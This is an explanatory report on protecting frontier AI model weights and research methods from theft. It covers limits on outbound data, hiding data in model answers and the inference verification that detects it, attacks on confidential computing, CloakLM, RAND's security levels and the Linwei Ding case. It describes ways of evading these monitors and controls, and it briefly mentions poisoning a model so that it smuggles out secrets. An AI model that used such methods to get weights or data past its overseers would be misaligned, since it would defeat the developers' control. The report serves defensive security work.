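Compression makes a text-only theft likely to succeed when it would otherwise almost certainly fail, but these figures overstate the thief's chances. No model in the MMLU tests was compressed 32-fold. At 14-fold, the text-only theft takes 431 days and succeeds 65% of the time. The daily chance of detection, *p*, matters even more. A developer with a 0.1% chance per day would take almost three years, on average, to notice an intruder. If the chance is 1% per day, the thief succeeds 15% of the time with 32-fold compression and about 1% of the time with 14-fold. The formula also keeps *p*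 the same however many accounts the thief runs, although 200,000 fake customers would surely be easier to spot than 200.

The type of output a service sends affects the speed of theft more than compression does. Sending each customer one image per day speeds up the theft about 50-fold compared with sending text alone. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that generate images, speech and video, with a tight limit on the data that passes between them. A thief who had taken over only the language model's servers would then be limited to the slow text-only rate.

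### Changing the weights to protect them

Brown and colleagues tried three defenses that alter the weights. In one, meant to make a model harder to compress, they trained a 1.5-billion-weight model with a penalty for weights that resemble each other, since compression exploits that similarity. The model became only 3–10% harder to compress, and the results were noisy. That would lengthen the 13-day transfer in the table above to about 14 days.

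Brown and colleagues also tested an idea from Buck Shlegeris, in which the server keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out, so that pieces stolen on different days won't fit together. For example, the server can multiply one of a pair of matrices by a third matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse, which preserves the product the model relies on. They found that a thief could convert the pieces back to a common form, and they recovered a single layer easily. Recovering a whole model at once was much harder, so the scheme may still hinder a thief, but they judged it insufficient by itself.

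The most successful method was a forensic watermark, a hidden 128-bit message in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it to one layer takes a tenth of a second on a single chip. Fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens flipped fewer than 3% of the raw bits, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. If stolen weights turn up, the developer can tell which server they were copied from and when.

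The watermark doesn't prevent theft, and the developer has to get hold of the stolen weights to read the message. An intelligence service that runs its copy in secret would probably never give the developer that chance. Brown and colleagues did not test the watermark against someone deliberately trying to remove it, and 1.2 million tokens is a very mild test compared with the billion tokens that the thief in their own scenario uses for repairs. The watermark still takes few enough resources to be worth adding, mainly against leakers and rival companies.

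### The text a service has to send

A cap of 1 megabit per second is realistic for an unreleased model, which has no customers. The developer's own staff may use it heavily, but Redwood Research suggests putting their machines next to the data center and capping the total traffic leaving both. Outbound limits are therefore strongest in the months of testing before release, when fear of theft is supposed to tempt a developer to deploy early. Release makes the weights easier to steal because the cap has to rise to serve customers.

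A data center's limit on outbound data must be high enough to let through the text its service generates. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, according to Redwood Research. That is roughly 140 billion tokens. Each token takes about 17 bits to encode if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, so a day's text comes to about 300 gigabytes, or 28 megabits per second. A thief who could use all of that capacity could steal a 2-terabyte model in a week, or in 12 hours if the model were compressed 14-fold. Popular services almost certainly send more text today.

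Greenblatt's answer was to compress the text. The data center with the valuable model would also hold a weaker model whose theft would be acceptable, and a second, less protected site would hold a copy of the weaker model. Since the weaker model can predict most of what the stronger one will write, the protected site only has to send corrections. In a small experiment by Fabien Roger, this took less than 1 bit per token, though 0.1 bits seemed unachievable without further measures, such as training the strong model to be more predictable. At 1 bit per token, sending the day's 140 billion tokens would require only 1.6 megabits per second. Stealing 2 terabytes of weights at that rate would take at least 114 days, or 8 days if the weights were compressed 14-fold.

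Greenblatt hoped that for the largest models, a developer might never have to send out as much data as the weights contain. He imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for every person on Earth. At 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the model's size. At the 1 bit per token that Roger's experiment supports, they would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights even before a thief compresses the weights. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, gave a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defense.

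In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) have since compressed text further. They losslessly reduced chatbot text to about 9% of its original size by fine-tuning the predicting model on the topic at hand, compared with 18% without fine-tuning. They also tested a method in which the strong model never sends text. A weak model drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, the strong model answers them, and the weak model revises its draft. Anyone with a copy of the weak model can regenerate the questions, so only the ten one-bit answers have to leave the protected site.

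On problems that the strong model could solve and the weak one could not, the weak model got between 7% and 72% right after receiving the ten one-bit answers, depending on the benchmark. But it did nearly as well on most benchmarks when it answered its own questions. On a set of school math problems, for example, it solved 19% this way and 23% with the strong model's help, and on a set of competition problems it did better alone. The strong model could also see the correct answer when it replied, which it couldn't in real use. The ordinary text compression is probably the more useful result for now, though the same methods let a thief fit more stolen secrets into each bit.

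### Checking answers for hidden data

The remaining way to slow the thief is to reduce the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Karvonen's *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024) was an early proposal to have a language model measure how surprising each outgoing message is. This would catch a thief who sends gibberish, but a more careful one can hide data in the choice between equally natural words while keeping the message normal in appearance.

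Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use a stricter test. They compare each answer with what the model should have written, using a method called inference verification (inference is the running of a trained model). It works as follows:

1. A machine at the edge of the system records every question and answer, with the version of the model and software that produced it and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
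2. A separate, isolated server picks a random sample of these records and runs them again on a trusted copy of the model.
3. For each token in the answer, this server calculates how likely an honest server would have been to write it.
4. Security staff look into answers that honest servers would rarely have written.

The seed makes this possible. To write its next token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a random number then decides between them. Suppose the model gives "tea" 60%, "coffee" 30% and "water" 10%. Laid end to end, "tea" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.6, "coffee" those from 0.6 to 0.9, and "water" the rest. If the seed produces 0.3, an honest server has to write "tea". (The servers in the experiments draw tokens by a slightly different method, but the principle is the same.)

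Even honest servers sometimes produce different words, because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on things like how many requests a server is handling at once. The border between "tea" and "coffee" might lie at 0.600 on one machine and 0.599 on another. This makes no difference if the seed produces 0.3, but if it produces 0.5995, one machine writes "tea" and the other "coffee". The verifier has to accept both, though "water" would still be suspicious. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2% of tokens were close calls of this kind.

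Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it. A model generates one token at a time, but it can calculate the probabilities for every position in a finished answer in a single pass, so the same hardware can check 3 to 10 times as much text as it can generate. The verifier predicts each token from the text the server actually wrote, so one harmless difference early in an answer doesn't cause mismatches later on.

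### How much a thief can still hide

The thief can hide data only in the choice among tokens that the verifier would accept. If the verifier would accept *k* different tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ *k* bits. This is 0 bits for one acceptable token, 1 bit for two, and about 17 bits if any token in the vocabulary is acceptable. The sum over all positions is an upper limit on how much data an answer can hide, whatever encoding the thief uses.

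The verifier's estimates aren't perfect. For the largest model tested, about 0.1% of honestly written tokens got the worst possible score. Rinberg and colleagues therefore added a second check that tests whether a token is among the model's most likely ones. If they accept a badly scored token only when it is among the 8 most likely, it can carry at most 3 bits. They treat other badly scored tokens as dangerous.

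The tests used four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, 500 prompts from real conversations, and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, a thief who avoided dangerous tokens could use less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, so stealing the weights through the model's answers would take at least 200 times longer than it would at full capacity. Very long prompts made the results slightly worse.

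The paper reports its false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the list of contributions. The rate applies to each token, so at 0.01% about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain a token marked dangerous, and at 1% nearly all would. The intended figure is probably 0.01%, but even at that rate a busy service would produce far too many flags for people to read. The developer would have to look for users or machines with unusually many flags, or have the server automatically rewrite flagged answers before sending them. Rinberg and colleagues leave this choice open because the best way to combine flags depends on how the thief spreads out the data.

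A thief who ignores the limit can send data faster but will probably get caught. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a random sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100. The required sample size doesn't grow with the size of the service. If the thief alters only one message in 10,000, a 99% chance of catching one requires a sample of about 46,000, which is still a tiny fraction of a day's traffic. The theft would then take 100 times longer.

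Verification slows theft more than compression speeds it up. At the service with 140 billion tokens a day, it would leave a thief 0.5% of the daily 300 gigabytes, or 1.5 gigabytes. Stealing a 2-terabyte model would then take about 3.7 years, or 97 days with 14-fold compression, compared with 12 hours if nobody checked. These times assume that the thief can read every answer the service sends. If the thief can read only the answers to 200,000 fake accounts, as in Brown and colleagues' scenario, the text-only theft that took 188 days would take about 20 years. Images, speech and video would need their own checks, since Rinberg and colleagues tested only text.

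### Conditions for the 200-fold slowdown

Some of the assumptions behind the 200-fold figure favor the thief, such as a receiver outside the building who knows the seed and the model's exact probabilities. Few real thieves would know both. Rinberg and colleagues can prove a tighter limit if the developer keeps the seed secret and the thief has little time to search for convenient answers. With a choice of two tokens at 2% of positions, that limit is about 0.02 bits per token, a quarter of what the 0.5% limit allows. They call this a very simplified picture.

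Other assumptions favor the defender, and the method could fail if any of them is wrong:

- The thief has not taken over the verification server, and cannot use it as another way out.
- The log is complete and nobody can alter it, and every message that leaves belongs to a recorded question.
- The thief cannot predict which answers the verifier will check.
- The thief cannot choose or influence the seed. Otherwise the choice of seed could itself carry the data.
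- Nothing leaks through side channels, such as the timing of the answers.

An intruder skilled enough to control the main servers might well get into the verification server too, but the verification server is easier to defend. It doesn't need to be fast, so it can run simple code that rarely changes. It sends out little more than a verdict, so the developer can cap its output very tightly.

The 0.5% limit also comes from ordinary conversations. It covers any way of hiding data in the answers to those prompts, but a thief can pick other prompts, and some may produce many more close calls. Rinberg and colleagues say nobody yet knows how many more. They also tested only the basic way of generating text. Many commercial services speed it up by using a smaller model to predict several tokens ahead, and some versions of that technique leave more room for hidden data.

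All the tested models are much smaller than frontier models. But the method seems to work outside the laboratory, since Anthropic said in October 2026 that it was running a prototype on its production traffic.

### Other ways out

Neither study covers how to stop a thief who can enter the building. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so compression hardly matters to someone who can carry one out. Greenblatt's plan for a data center that could enforce upload limits shows how much physical security is needed to prevent this. The building has thick concrete walls and a single entrance. Guards scan everyone who leaves, and staff work in groups and watch each other. Several independent devices measure the traffic on the outgoing cable, so a thief can't get past the upload limit by tampering with one of them. Greenblatt still listed drilling through the walls as a risk, but thought that forcing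 thieves to try something like that would be a big win.

An employee with valid credentials can copy a snapshot of the weights to outside storage, possibly without having to disguise the transfer. Inference verification would not detect this because the copying doesn't involve a customer's query. A cap on outbound data would slow the copying, but only if it covered the networks where developers train and test models as well as the servers that handle customer queries.

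Backups are another weak point because developers usually encrypt them and may guard them less closely than the live weights. A thief who has copied an encrypted backup from somewhere else needs only the key from the protected site, and a key is too short for any realistic data limit to stop. The developer therefore has to protect its backups and keys as carefully as the weights.

Some intruders may want only to use the model, not to take its weights. If they control the servers, they can run it there without safeguards, so only its answers have to leave the data center. Greenblatt thought this was probably considerably less bad than theft, though it could still cause huge problems. He guessed that a developer could make it hard for intruders to do this without eventually being detected.

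The limits in both studies would only delay a patient thief. How useful the delay is depends on how quickly the model goes out of date. If Amodei is right that Chinese developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind, a theft that takes 3.7 years gives a Chinese rival nothing it couldn't have built itself by then. One that takes 97 days could still save it several months. Even an old copy would be useful to a criminal who wants a model that can help make a biological weapon, unless an equally capable one is free to download by the time the theft is complete.

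## Keeping weights secret on hardware others control

A cap on outbound data works only if someone the developer trusts controls the data center's outbound connection. Many models run in data centers owned by cloud companies, some of them in other countries. An administrator there would not have to disguise stolen weights as chatbot answers, and the host country's government could seize the machines.

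A developer can encrypt a model's weights on disk and while they travel over a network, so that anyone who copies the files gets only scrambled data. But a chip needs the unencrypted weights to answer a question. Most models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that code and data must be unencrypted in a GPU's memory while it works on them. A popular model's weights stay exposed for as long as the service runs because, as Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM*, a server loads the weights once and then keeps them in memory, unchanged, through what may be millions of requests.

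### How confidential computing works

Cloud customers usually rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that may share a physical server with others. A program called the hypervisor runs the virtual machines and can normally read everything in them, and so can anyone who controls it. Confidential computing closes a virtual machine to the hypervisor. With Intel or AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, it works roughly like this:

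1. The processor starts a confidential virtual machine and gives it its own encryption key. It encrypts whatever that machine writes to memory, and the hypervisor never gets the key.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software that the machine has loaded. If anyone changes a line of the software, the fingerprint changes too.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint, and the GPU signs a report on its own state. They use keys that trace back to secrets built into the chips. Nvidia, for example, burns a unique key into each GPU at the factory.
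4. The developer checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. This check is called remote attestation.
5. Only if everything matches does the developer send the key that decrypts the weights.

A cloud administrator who added a few lines of code to copy the weights would therefore not receive the key. But attestation shows only that the approved software is running, and that software may still have flaws.

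The table follows a model's weights from storage to a GPU and back, assuming that the hardware works as its makers intend.

| Where the weights are | Who could read them without protection | Who could read them with it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted on the cloud's disks | Anyone with the key, perhaps including the cloud company | The developer and the software it approved |
| Decrypted in the server's main memory | Anyone who controls the hypervisor or taps the memory | The approved software |
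| On the link from processor to GPU | Anyone who taps the link | Nobody along the way |
| In the GPU's memory, in use | Anyone who controls the host, and possibly intruders on neighboring machines | The approved software, and perhaps someone who can open the chip and probe it |
| Back on disk, after fine-tuning | Anyone with the key, or with access to main memory before encryption | The developer and the approved software |

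A model that only answers questions skips the last step, because its weights don't change.

Sources disagree about whether Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the previous generation, the H100, does not, but said that Blackwell does. Jain and colleagues say that both generations only control access to the memory. Their evidence on Blackwell is weak, because they cite the study by Gu and colleagues, who tested the H100. Nvidia keeps much of the design secret, so outsiders can't easily settle the question. If Jain and colleagues are right, someone who got past the access controls could read the weights directly.

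### What it costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows down a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each job on the same machine with and without this protection. With it, a model with 229 billion weights was about 1.5% slower at answering questions on four GPUs and 3% slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower.

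The GPUs calculated as fast with protection as without it. The delay came from encrypting the commands that the processor sends to the GPUs and the traffic between GPUs. In a synthetic test, each step of text generation took 181 commands, and protection made the step 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the commands once and had the GPU replay them as a batch, the step took only 4% longer. Services that run standard software without such changes can lose 30–40% of their speed.

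Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a vendor of the technology, measured its overhead but didn't test its security. Their comparison looks careful, but it covers only one server. Each B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a 2-terabyte model needs at least 11 of them, more than the server has. NVIDIA says its newer Rubin platform is the first to protect a whole rack of machines as one unit. According to Jain and colleagues, the protection still doesn't cover traffic between racks, and one unprotected machine in a group is enough to break it.

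If a developer protected only the copies that serve customers, a model would be safer after release than before it, which would give the developer another reason to release early. The developer can avoid this by testing on confidential machines too. Testing mostly consists of running the model, so the slowdown would probably be about as small as it is when serving customers. Protecting training slows it more, by 10–13%, but that is close to the 10% that Aschenbrenner thought worth accepting to keep research from being stolen.

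*AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing as its fourth most important recommendation. Microsoft and OpenAI are working on it together, as are Amazon and Anthropic, but Jain and colleagues say most models still run without it.

### Attacks on protected machines

The confidential virtual machine holds the decrypted weights before the GPU does, and it controls the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that breaking into it undermines the GPU's protection as well. Since 2025, researchers have found several ways to break in, some of them cheap.

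In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used secondhand parts to build a device that sits between a server's memory and processor and records the traffic. They spent under $1,000, while an earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack, which they disclosed in October 2025, also requires control of the server's software.

The attack works because current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognize repeated values. Intel's older consumer chips varied the encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. Intel gave up that defense to protect up to a terabyte. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), a fix requires changes to the encryption hardware inside the processor.

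Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a fully updated Intel machine. With it, they could sign a false attestation report for any computer. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running their software without protection, by using a report from a different machine. A developer that relied on attestation alone could therefore send its decryption key to a thief.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device with $159 in parts that someone can install in minutes. After that one visit, the attacker does everything else through software. The device silently discards some of the processor's writes to memory, leaving old data in place. That data still decrypts correctly, so the processor cannot tell it is out of date. On Intel machines, the researchers used this to make a virtual machine with a hidden back door pass as an approved one. They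 could also switch another customer's confidential machine into a debugging mode that let the host read its memory, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. A stronger Intel setting prevents the debugging attack but does not stop the back-doored machine from passing as approved. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* says the effect on AMD's confidential computing is more limited.

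The makers do not dispute these findings. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the company considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same and adds that AMD plans no fix. Both companies responded similarly to DDRop, which SC Media reports cannot be fixed with a simple software patch.

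That is a reasonable way to define a product, but it conflicts with how many customers use the product. They want protection from the cloud company, which owns the building, runs the hypervisor and can send a technician to the rack. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who could get physical access, including contractors, anyone who handles the server during delivery, and governments that can compel access. Confidential computing still helps a lot against a remote intruder or a dishonest administrator who never enters the building. An amateur could easily afford the $159, but probably couldn't reach a server in a guarded data center.

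Some attacks don't require physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that a malicious cloud host can carry out on AMD processors using only software. The host interferes with the startup process so that the processor never sets up the table controlling access to memory, yet reports that it has. The host can then read and change the customer's data. The attack worked every time, and AMD issued firmware updates. Five months after the April 2026 disclosure, XCA's *Mior* (2026) reported another software-only attack that stops AMD's processors from setting up their protections.

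Intel's version has had similar problems. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) found five vulnerabilities, one of which let a hypervisor fully compromise a confidential machine. Intel had fixed all five by the end of 2025. A developer can require these updates before it releases its key, so such flaws don't last as long as the physical ones. But a host that learned of a flaw before the chip maker did could exploit it until it was fixed.

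### Where the machine is, and who made it

Attestation identifies the software a server runs but not the server's location. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into how clients connect to protected servers. An attacker could show the client a genuine attestation report from a legitimate server but divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affected products including a system Meta built for WhatsApp.

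A machine's location matters because a thief with a stolen signing key could make a machine at home pose as one in a data center. Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers verify that a machine is in a secure cloud data center, or accept only specific processors that they know to be there. A developer rents its servers under contract, so it should be able to get a list of those processors. The list would stop the thief with a machine at home, but not the data center's owner.

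Confidential computing also requires trust in the chip maker, because every attestation report depends on the maker's keys. If someone stole those keys, or a government forced the maker to misuse them, a fake machine could pass as a real one. Secrets inside individual chips can also leak. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret of an AMD EPYC Milan server processor using only software.

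Nvidia's design is hard for outsiders to check because most of the relevant parts are closed, although Nvidia publishes some of its software. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the design from patents, public talks and intercepted messages between components, and they could not say for certain which of two processors inside the GPU performs attestation. They reported their security findings to Nvidia. A developer that relies on this design has to take much of its security on trust, though a closed design isn't necessarily unsafe.

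### Scrambling the layout of the weights

Jain and colleagues worry instead that someone outside the serving software might read a GPU's memory directly. Their paper describes three possible sources of such an attack: another customer or compromised machine on the same infrastructure, another customer's GPU on the same high-speed network, and a person who physically taps the hardware. In each case, the attacker would get raw numbers without the records that show which numbers belong to which part of the model.

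Ordinary software makes those records almost unnecessary. For speed, it stores the weights in large unbroken blocks, in the same order as the model's layers. CloakLM removes this regularity in three ways:

- It loads the layers in random order.
- It scatters each layer over physical pages of memory, 2 megabytes at a time, and can reshuffle them later. The GPU keeps a map of the pages, so the model runs as before.
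- It fills the link between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows down anyone copying data over that link.

To test the scattering, Jain and colleagues copied a GPU's memory and tried to rebuild the model by reordering blocks until the result gave a known correct answer. Without CloakLM, they recovered up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't rebuild even 64-megabyte models in that time. A model of that size fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in 32!, or about 3 × 10³⁵, ways.

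A cleverer thief would look for clues to the order of the pages instead of trying every possibility. Neighboring pages of the same matrix may be statistically similar, and the model may resemble an earlier one that its developer released openly. CloakLM also offers no protection against a thief who can read the map, and a complete copy of a GPU's memory could well include it, because GPUs usually keep such maps in their own memory. Jain and colleagues want to make rebuilding a model as hard as training a new one, but they tested CloakLM only against existing attacks. One test simulated a tapped link on a small yes-or-no classifier of a type used for images. CloakLM reduced the rebuilt copy's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than chance.

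These defences add little delay to loading or running a model. Shuffling takes about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the extra traffic added 9 seconds to the loading of an 8-billion-weight model and 36 seconds to that of a 30-billion-weight one. At that rate, a trillion weights would take about 20 minutes longer to load, or less if several servers loaded them in parallel. Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in running models as long as they reshuffled no more than about once every thousand steps. The extra traffic also increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over 8 minutes, but that delay would matter little to a thief who had avoided detection up to that point.

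CloakLM also assumes that the operating system, the hypervisor and the GPU drivers are trustworthy. In a rented virtual machine, the cloud company controls the hypervisor, so CloakLM doesn't protect the weights from the administrators whom confidential computing is designed to keep out. It is most useful on hardware that doesn't support confidential computing, or as an extra layer on a confidential machine in case someone gains access to the GPU's memory.

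### A sealed module for weights

*AI Security Priorities* proposes going further with a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the calculations with them. The module builds on RAND's earlier idea of a device that runs a model and releases only its answers. A confidential machine depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any of them may expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, hypervisor or drivers, and would accept only a few fixed commands.

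It would need several things that don't yet exist together:

- A chip that can run a large model but has no command for reading out the weights. It would keep them in a separate store that the developer can write to once, and fixed circuits would prevent them from leaking into the area that holds questions and answers.
- A second, independent circuit that watches the chip and raises an alarm if it does anything unexpected.
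- A casing that detects tampering and erases the contents. It would have to resist top-priority state operations, including attempts to read secrets from the chip's power use or radio signals. Existing standards for sealed devices were not written with such attackers in mind.
- A way to install updates and change keys without opening a gap in the protection, and a decision about who holds those keys.
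- Limits on what the answers reveal, since a thief can also train a copy on a model's outputs.

*AI Security Priorities* suggests aiming to keep the slowdown below 10%. It cites leading firms' estimates that tamper resistance against states will take 18 months to 4 years to develop, which would put completion between early 2028 and mid-2030. It estimates that the full module will take several years.

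TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes new AMD chips with a layer of sensors on the back that detects physical attacks and stops a chip from starting if someone removes the layer. The chips are meant for uses such as defense systems and network equipment, not for running frontier models, and samples are due in the second half of 2027. AMD warns that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof. A frontier model needs many far larger chips working together, so the estimate of several years seems plausible and may be optimistic.

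The module's fixed design makes it secure but also limits its use. Like RAND's design for SL5 data centers, it suits running finished models but not training new ones. Developers also change how their models work from year to year, so a module designed in 2027 might not run the models of 2030.

### Which attackers each approach stops

The table compares the approaches. Its last column describes the module as planned.

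| Attacker | Confidential computing | CloakLM | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote hacker who controls the hypervisor | Stops most, if the developer requires updates | No protection | Should stop |
| Neighboring customer who can read GPU memory | Should stop | Slows down | Should stop |
| Technician who taps the link to the GPU | Stops | Slows down | Should stop |
| Cloud company or government with the machine and its hypervisor | Does not reliably stop | No protection | Might stop |
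| Intruder inside the approved software | No protection | No protection | Should stop |
| Chip maker, or someone with its root keys | No protection | No protection | Depends on who makes it and holds the keys |

Confidential computing gives the approved software the decrypted weights, so a hacker who finds a flaw in that software can read the weights without attacking the hardware. The developer still needs to keep the software small, check it carefully, and limit how much data it can send out.

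For a released model in a well-guarded data center, confidential computing is probably worth its 1–3% overhead, because it prevents most of the cloud company's staff from taking the weights. But if a state badly wants an unreleased model, the developer should keep that model off any machine whose owner, or owner's government, it would not trust with the weights, until something like the secure weight module exists.

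## Theft of research methods

Attackers can steal the methods a developer used to produce its best model weights even if the weights stay on trusted machines. RAND calls these methods "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and know-how that make AI systems noticeably better or cheaper. They might include ways to clean training data, improve a model after pre-training, or run a finished model faster.

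Unlike a stolen model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. RAND gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Someone who obtained the method before its inventors published it would have had no model to run, but could have made their own later models much more useful.

Research methods also take little information to convey. Experts at a RAND workshop said that even the idea behind the transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. Limits on outbound data don't prevent this kind of theft, because two thousand pages of plain text take up about 6 megabytes, which pass through a cap of 1 megabit per second in under a minute.

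RAND cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard about every eight months. At that rate, stealing a year's worth of methods would help a rival about as much as tripling its number of chips. This rate is an average over many methods, many of them published, so a single theft would usually be worth far less. A thief also needs chips, data and good engineers to use a training method. A criminal gang could do little with a stolen method except sell it, so the likely thieves are rival companies and states.

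### The Linwei Ding case

The best-documented theft of AI secrets from a frontier developer took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on the software that runs GPUs in Google's AI data centers. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024), he uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 21, 2022 until May 2023. He copied text into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

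The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Ding took more than 2,000 pages describing the chips Google designs for AI, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The list does not include model weights or instructions for training a model. Most of what Ding took was about how to build the machines, which only partly overlaps with what RAND means by algorithmic insights.

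In June 2022, a startup in China offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and by May 2023 he had founded his own, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. In his pitch to possible investors, he said he could copy what Google had designed and adapt it into a supercomputer for AI.

In December 2023, Google noticed a later upload. Ding told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. Google found those only around December 29, more than 19 months after the first upload, when it learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. The Wire China reports that Google learned of the presentation from a tip.

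Google took reasonable care by ordinary standards. It restricted sensitive files to staff who needed them, logged file transfers, and compared employees' login locations with their badge scans. But Ding needed the files for his work, and a colleague scanned Ding's badge while he was in China. The logs recorded the uploads, but investigators found them only after they had a reason to look.

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets (Justice Department, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). In February 2025 they increased the theft counts to seven and added seven counts of economic espionage, which means stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that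 Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026).

Ding's conviction on the theft counts stands. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The standard range was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too light. In October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. The Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

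*Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling. At the sentencing he called it "systematic" and "brazen," according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. If the first description is right, the case is more worrying for developers, because a disorganized amateur went unnoticed for 19 months at a company with one of the world's largest security teams, and a trained spy would probably not have pitched investors in public as the engineer did.

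### RAND's levels for methods

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) lists 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as its 2024 report on weights. Thirty-eight carry over from that report. The six new ones are:

- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out of current employees in friendly conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
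- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that the model later smuggles out secrets.

RAND's experts worried most about spies and talkative employees. They also thought that even an amateur could exploit several of the 44 attack vectors, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the developer's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

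RAND then defined five cumulative insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. Each level also assumes suitable protection for the weights, since weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

| Level | Meant to stop | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Monitoring of important computers and networks, private copies of AI models for internal tests |
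| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Access by job role, encrypted disks and messages, sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for leavers |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments, labeled and tracked documents, no personal devices for research, software that flags unusual behavior by staff |
| ISL4 | Routine operations by leading states | Encryption between compartments, networks with no outside connection, two-person access, shielded and soundproof rooms, limits on travel and remote work |
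| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by leading states | Work only in approved secure sites, government-style clearances, nobody in more than one top compartment, housing on site |

A compartment is a group of people who are allowed to know about one area of research but not others. RAND treats compartments as the central principle for protecting research methods, because a developer can't lock a method in one place the way it can lock up a file of weights. RAND thinks developers could probably start on ISL1 to ISL3 now, but ISL4 and ISL5 would change how a company works and might require government help.

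RAND's report has less evidence behind it than its detail suggests. RAND consulted 20 experts, of whom only one listed expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. Most of the others worked in security, so they can probably judge how a thief would get in better than how much a measure would slow down research. The experts agreed on compartments and the lowest security levels but split over expensive physical defenses. Most of those with an intelligence background considered shielded rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

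### Following one method through a company

Suppose a team discovers a training recipe, consisting of a data order and settings, that halves the cost of one stage of training. At ISL2, only people whose role requires it can open the recipe's code, and at ISL3 the login system enforces compartment boundaries. An AI coding assistant trained on the whole codebase may bypass these controls by suggesting lines of the recipe to an engineer on another team. ISL2 therefore limits which secrets a developer may use as training data for its own models.

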